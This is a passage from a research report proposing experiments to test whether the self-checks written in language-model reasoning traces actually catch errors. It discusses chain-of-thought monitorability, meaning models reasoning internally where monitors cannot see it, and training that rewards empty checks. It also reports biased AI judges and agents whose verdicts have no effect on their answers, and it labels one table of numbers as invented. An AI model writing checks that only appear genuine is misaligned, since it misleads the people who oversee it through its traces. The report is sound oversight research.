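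Ren and colleagues found that early in fine-tuning, models often wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. With more training, responses became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more self-verification. This suggests that models may learn the wording of exploration before they learn to explore effectively. However, the researchers identified these behaviours with rules based on textual cues and did not test whether the later checks caught more errors.

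Kambhampati's argument and this reply also concern different properties of traces. A trace can be useful to the computation without accurately reporting it, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer. So neither evidence that models learn useful procedures from text nor evidence that some traces are meaningless shows whether a given "let me check" reports a real comparison.

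### When models need to write less

How much a model needs its trace is also changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can solve more without writing any reasoning when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better, and with some changes to the architecture. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces say. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model through its trace, but expects this monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what their fine-tuned versions can do without a trace.

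One such architecture is the looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing a token, so the model can compute more before it writes anything down. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used this method in part of its Astra model, and safety experts worry that people will no longer be able to follow reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

Looping could affect checks in particular. The small chat models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied often missed wrong sums because they computed the correct sum too late in the network to compare it with the wrong one. A looped model feeds results from later layers back through earlier ones, so it could in principle make this comparison without writing the correct sum down.

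A model may also stop needing to write its checks before it stops needing to write its solutions. Finding the factors of 8,633 may take many divisions, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes only one multiplication. The model could therefore depend on its trace for the search and still do the check internally. But checking that 8,633 has no prime factor below 89 would require repeating most of the search, which the model might need to write down.

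Whether a model needs to write out a check therefore depends on the model and the particular check, as well as on how hard the whole problem is. A researcher could measure this by showing the model right and wrong results and comparing how often it catches errors and raises false alarms when it must answer at once and when it can write first. If writing improves these rates, the written work contributes to the verdict. If it doesn't, the model may be reporting a check it has already done internally, or it may be unable to check the result either way.

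As models improve, more of their written checks on easy benchmarks will probably become unnecessary, even if their checks on harder problems still matter. A rising share of decorative checks on MATH-500 would then be weak evidence of how a model checks its work near the limit of its ability.

Training could also strengthen the connection between traces and answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for how much they reduce uncertainty about the model's own output. This stage made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had become less informative, and it made other models' traces more relevant to their final answers. But the reward would not necessarily favour genuine verification. "Let me check. Yes, it's 406" is highly informative about a model's output if the model then answers 406, even though 406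 is wrong.

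## A combined test built on labelled traces

Training can reward a check that compares nothing, so an experimenter has to test what a model's checks do, which labels alone can't show. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, labelled backtracking in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. On AIME 2024, moderate to severe backtracking in the last twentieth of a trace was about six times as common when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The late backtracking may have caused the wrong answers, or the model may have backtracked because it was already failing, and the labels would be the same in both cases.

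Interventions can separate such explanations, but the experimenter needs labels to know where to intervene. The protocol below uses both, combining methods that researchers have mostly used separately. It is this report's proposal and has no results yet.

### Labelling the checks

The test needs an open-weight model and a set of problems that the model usually solves. A judge reads the unedited traces, marks where each check begins and labels what kind of check it is. The table shows four labels applied to a trace in which the model has just found that the roots of x² − 11x + 24 = 0 are 3 and 8.

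| Kind of check | Example | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Working through the quadratic formula again: (11 ± 5)/2 gives 8 and 3 | A formula the model remembers wrongly both times |
| Substitution back | 9 − 33 + 24 = 0 and 64 − 88 + 24 = 0 | A missing root |
| Second method | Factoring the expression as (x − 3)(x − 8) | A misreading of the problem that affects both methods |
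| Restatement | "So the roots are 3 and 8, which looks right" | Any error, unless the model compares something internally |

The equation comes from an experiment in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), which gave two Claude models calculation tools and secretly altered some of the results. For this equation, the altered result gave the root 8 but left out 3. Substituting 8 into the equation would have confirmed that root without revealing the missing one. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead remarked that a quadratic typically has two solutions, factored the expression and found both. Because the catch rate depends on both the kind of check and the kind of error, the experimenter should report it for each pairing.

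Other work suggests that the kind of check matters. *SVSR* (2026) compares two ways models can check answers to problems with images. Solving the problem again gave more accurate verdicts overall but was strongly biased towards confirming the answer, while proof by contradiction was more balanced. In *BiVerify* (2026), "backward" verification produced a net gain of 199 right answers and "forward" verification 40. Those totals depend partly on how often, and in what order, the system used each direction, so they don't show which catches errors better.

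Existing codebooks are mostly too coarse for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues' rules for sorting low-scoring steps put "check" and "substitute" in one verification category. *Self-Verification Dilemma* counted a step as reflective only if it explicitly mentioned the model's own reasoning, so it excluded recalculations that the model didn't announce. Four kinds of check may also be too few. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also lists checking units and checking that a solution has used every condition in the problem.

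The experimenter should fix the labels before making any edits. After an edit, a model might switch from restating a result to recalculating it because it has detected the error. Regrouping the traces by what the model wrote after the edit would count these successful catches as recalculations and understate how often checks first labelled as restatements catch errors.

### The arms

Suppose a trace reaches 17 × 24 = 408 and then begins a check. The experimenter cuts the trace just before the check's first word and has the model continue from four versions of the shortened trace. This follows Jia and Mu's procedure of altering a trace, cutting it and having the model continue.

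| | Check kept | Check deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | The text gives 408, and the model writes its check | The text gives 408, and the model goes on to the next step |
| Wrong result | The text gives 406, and the model writes its check | The text gives 406, and the model goes on to the next step |

The two results should differ as little as possible apart from one being right and the other wrong. Resampling the step, as suggested earlier for planted errors, provides both versions in the model's own words. If the wrong number appears more than once before the check, every mention has to match, or the model could catch the error just by comparing digits. The error should also stay in the model's own text, since Tsui found that models are more likely to correct the same error in a user's message. Errors should be embedded at several depths, because *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction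 Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites evidence that the success of corrections doesn't rise or fall steadily with depth.

In the arms that keep the check, the experimenter supplies the check's original opening words, such as "Let me check", so that a check begins after either result. Further runs without those words would show whether the model is more likely to start checking after a wrong result.

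The experimenter deletes the check by supplying the opening of the step that originally followed it. If the model returns to the check a few sentences later, the experimenter has to remove it again, as Macar and colleagues did with ideas that came back. The model also needs enough tokens to finish in every arm. In tests by Dip and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and a second call that asked it to verify its answer raised this to 75.5%. But doubling the first call's limit, with no verification, gave 76.0%. Much of the apparent benefit of checking therefore came from giving the model enough tokens to finish.

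The last measurement is a correctness probe, applied at the final token before the check begins. The experimenter should train it on right and wrong results for the same problems, so that it can't rely on differences in difficulty, and test it on new problems. The resampled right steps matter here too, because a probe might respond to any edit. Phan and colleagues trained probes that separated final answers written after a planted error from ordinary ones, with an AUC of at least 0.996, although both groups of answers were right. They argue that the corrupted text alone doesn't explain this result, since runs that recovered from the error also differed from runs that didn't. A comparison with edits that contain no error would test this more directly.

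### Why the judge must not know the arm

The outcomes that matter in each run are the check's verdict, the number that later steps use, and the final answer. A program can usually extract the last two, but someone has to read the verdict. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* shows how badly outside information can distort that reading.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question. The analysis covers only questions the researchers judged sound. Physicists and language models labelled the first false step in each solution, and eight other models then looked for errors with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, giving these judges the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they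 flagged by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, the share changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3), so there was no sign that having the answer helped the judges check the reasoning.

The researchers confirmed this by changing only the answer they supplied to seven of the judges. When they presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as correct, the flagging rate was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When they paired a sound solution with a wrong answer presented as correct, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step inside the argument, although the labels showed no error there.

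A judge who knew that 406 was planted could similarly read "Hmm, 406, okay" as a rejection. Enough such readings would make an empty check look genuine. Hiding the name of the arm is not enough, because a capable judge can multiply 17 by 24 and see that 406 is wrong. The experimenter should withhold the problem and the reference answer, replace the checked number with a symbol, and ask only whether the text accepts or rejects it.

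### Reading the results

| Pattern | Reading | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is the same after right and wrong results | Performed | The model can't recognise this error |
| The verdict differs, and the answer follows it | Genuine | The model would have recovered without the check |
| The verdict differs, and the answer ignores it | Decorative | The model tried to repair the error and failed |
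| The probe separates right from wrong results before any of the check's text, and the verdict agrees | Internal check, then reported | The verdict doesn't use what the probe detects |

For the first pattern, the experimenter can ask the model in a new conversation whether 17 × 24 is 406. If the answer is no, the model can recognize the error, but its check didn't use that ability. The arms without a check address the second alternative by showing how often the model recovers anyway.

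Failed repairs are common enough to matter. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line repaired only 49.36% of the errors their own checks had exposed. The proposed test distinguishes a failed repair from a verdict that had no effect by looking at the number the model uses next. If the model rejects 406 but still uses it, the verdict had no effect. If it works out 418 instead, the verdict changed what it did next, even though the answer is still wrong.

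The fourth pattern can occur together with the second, as Kumaran and colleagues found on factual questions. Before Gemma 3 27B was told to verify its answer, a probe could distinguish the errors it would later flag from those it would accept, with an AUC of 0.89. The model then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had approved. Their patching experiment provided the evidence that the verdict depended on such information, and testing for this dependence in a long trace would require the same experiment.

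### An invented data set

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 traces for each kind of check, all from different problems, and runs each trace once in every arm. The numbers below are invented, and all except the AUC are counts out of 100.

| Kind of check | Right results rejected | Wrong results rejected | Right answers after a wrong result, check kept | Right answers after a wrong result, check deleted | Probe AUC before the check |
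|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | 4 | 52 | 55 | 15 | 0.56 |
| Substitution back | 3 | 60 | 22 | 18 | 0.58 |
| Second method | 12 | 14 | 17 | 15 | 0.55 |
| Restatement | 2 | 40 | 46 | 41 | 0.91 |

The recalculations are genuine. Their catch rate is 52% and their false-alarm rate is 4%, and deleting them reduces the number of right answers by 40. The probe finds little before they begin, so the comparison probably depends on the written working.

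Substitution has the highest catch rate but hardly changes the answers. Suppose that after 45 of the 60 rejections, later steps still use the rejected number. These checks would then mostly have no effect on the solution, because the model writes that the number is wrong but keeps using it.

The second methods look performed. Perhaps the model starts a different derivation and adjusts it to reach the number it already has. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 14% and 12% runs from about −7 to +11 points, so these checks could still catch some errors. An experimenter who wants to call a check performed should decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, and collect enough traces to rule out a larger one.

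The restatements contain no working, yet the model rejects 40% of the wrong results. The probe separates right results from wrong ones before the first word of the check, and the model recovers almost as often when the check is deleted. This is consistent with the model checking the result internally and the text only reporting the outcome. Someone who judged these checks by their labels would probably have trusted the second methods and dismissed the restatements.

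Half the results in this experiment are wrong, far more than in normal use. If only 100 of 1,000 results were wrong, recalculation would reject 52 of the wrong ones and 36 of the 900 right ones. About 41% of its rejections would be mistakes, even though the check is genuine.

### How many traces the test needs

Suppose one kind of check catches 30% of wrong results and another catches 50%. By convention, an experiment should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For two independent groups, the number of traces needed in each is

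n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.3 and 0.5, n is about 93 traces with a wrong result for each kind of check. Smaller differences need many more. Telling the invented catch rates of 52% and 60% apart would take about 600 traces of each kind.

These figures assume independent traces, but traces on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If each problem supplies m traces whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the experimenter has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five traces per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, and 93 becomes 205. The 6,000 traces that Rezazadeh and Davoodi labelled came from 60 problems, with 100 traces each. At the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 195 independent traces, so adding problems would help far more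 than adding traces on the same ones.

The analysis must also allow for this. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each question, so they calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling questions, keeping each question's solutions together.

### Making an abandoned alternative the right one

The same design can test exploration. In the Countdown example from Lee and colleagues, the model had to reach 28 using the numbers 20, 14 and 40. It tried 40 − 14 + 20, got 46 and moved on. An experimenter could change the target to 46 in the prompt and in the earlier verdicts, cut the trace right after the model writes the total, and let the model continue from there. If the attempt was real exploration, the model should now accept 46. The unchanged version, with the target still 28, is the control, because a model that accepted 46 in both versions would not be exploring.

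Countdown makes this easy because changing one number makes the alternative correct. In other problems, the experimenter has to know whether an abandoned line of reasoning could have succeeded. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) determines this exactly for three kinds of puzzle. A language model labels what each step does, such as deriving a result or closing a branch, and a program tracks the state of the puzzle and calculates whether a solution is still reachable. Of the steps flagged as premature changes of course because of words such as "alternatively", half left branches that could no longer succeed. A label that records only a change of approach would not distinguish sensible changes from premature ones.

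Human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the system flagged as abandoning a line of reasoning too early, so it isn't a finished labelling tool. Its calculation of which branches are viable is more useful here, because it would let an experimenter compare how often a model drops viable and non-viable branches.

A model that drops a good branch may have considered it seriously and misjudged it, so dropping it doesn't prove that the exploration was empty. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) tested abandoned lines and found that a notable share of first attempts in wrong responses were sufficient to reach the right answer. Only the difference between the two arms shows whether the decision to drop a line depended on how the attempt went.

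The model also has to be capable of using the alternative. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the start of a correct solution from a stronger model, on mathematics problems they rarely or never solved alone. On the problems shared by all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. In an exploration test, that failure could be mistaken for a refusal to consider the alternative. Li and Goyal also interrupted 15 models' traces with the start of reasoning about another question. On mathematics problems that every model had solved eight times out of eight, the models' success rates after the interruption ranged from 29.3% to 98.4%. Some models may therefore follow almost any inserted line of reasoning, which is another reason to include an alternative that fails.

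### Adding natural errors

A model may treat its own mistakes differently from planted ones. In tests on medical images with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *Verification Mirage* found that models favoured their own answers over other models' answers, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. The experimenter should therefore report catch rates for natural errors separately from those for planted errors.

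Yeadon and colleagues provide a careful standard for labelling such errors in physics solutions. They label the earliest false claim, even if the model later corrects it. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does. Exploration was still the largest source of disagreement in their pilot study. In the main study, the physicists and the language models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. The researchers settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed each label. They also judged the benchmark's reference answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, so even a program that marks final answers needs a checked answer key.

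This set can't provide the traces for the proposed test. The models wrote its numbered solutions on request, so these aren't raw reasoning traces, and the models' weights are closed. The set also contains few errors that the models are known to have corrected. Of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a reasoning error, in eight the error was either in an exploratory branch or corrected before the conclusion.

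DeltaBench, an earlier resource, has long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The first two models have open weights, so researchers can continue their traces. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 1,236 traces section by section for errors, changes of strategy and reflection. They identified the first wrong step in each erroneous section and gave a correction. They also marked where each reflection starts and whether it is correct.

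The paper reports that about 67.8% of reflections were useless, counting a reflection as useful if it leads to the right answer. That definition doesn't separate missed errors from failed repairs. If a model correctly rejects a number and then miscalculates its replacement, the check has worked but the reflection counts as useless. Luo and colleagues avoid this by scoring each stage separately. They replayed each agent's actions up to its first complete solution, ran the official test on that solution, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict. The agents detected 61.43% of wrong solutions and accepted about 90% of right ones. The same scoring method can be used for checks inside a trace, but these rates don't carry over because the agents checked mostly by running commands.

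Natural errors can also have a matched control. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returns to the last valid part of a failed trace and samples new continuations, some of which reach the right answer. An experimenter could compare the checks in those successful continuations with any check that followed the original error.

### When only summaries are available

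People who can see only a summary of a trace can't cut the raw trace before a check, change a number in it or read the activations. Their labels are also doubtful, because a summary may not show what kind of check the trace contained. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which the usefulness of summaries and traces for predicting correctness varied substantially with how strong the reader was and whether the reader saw the prompt.

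Outsiders can still plant errors in what the model receives, as Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi did with tool results. When nothing prompted the models to verify, altered results lowered accuracy from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the system made them reconsider before finishing, both reached 100%, and each wrongly distrusted an unaltered result in only one of 31 runs. But in 11 of the 55 altered runs with reconsideration, the model repeated the tool call and received the true result, because the alteration applied only once. Some models also corrected the answer without mentioning an error.

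Such an experiment measures how often the whole system recovers. It can't show which check in the hidden trace caught the error, or whether any written check did. For closed models, only the developers can run the full test.
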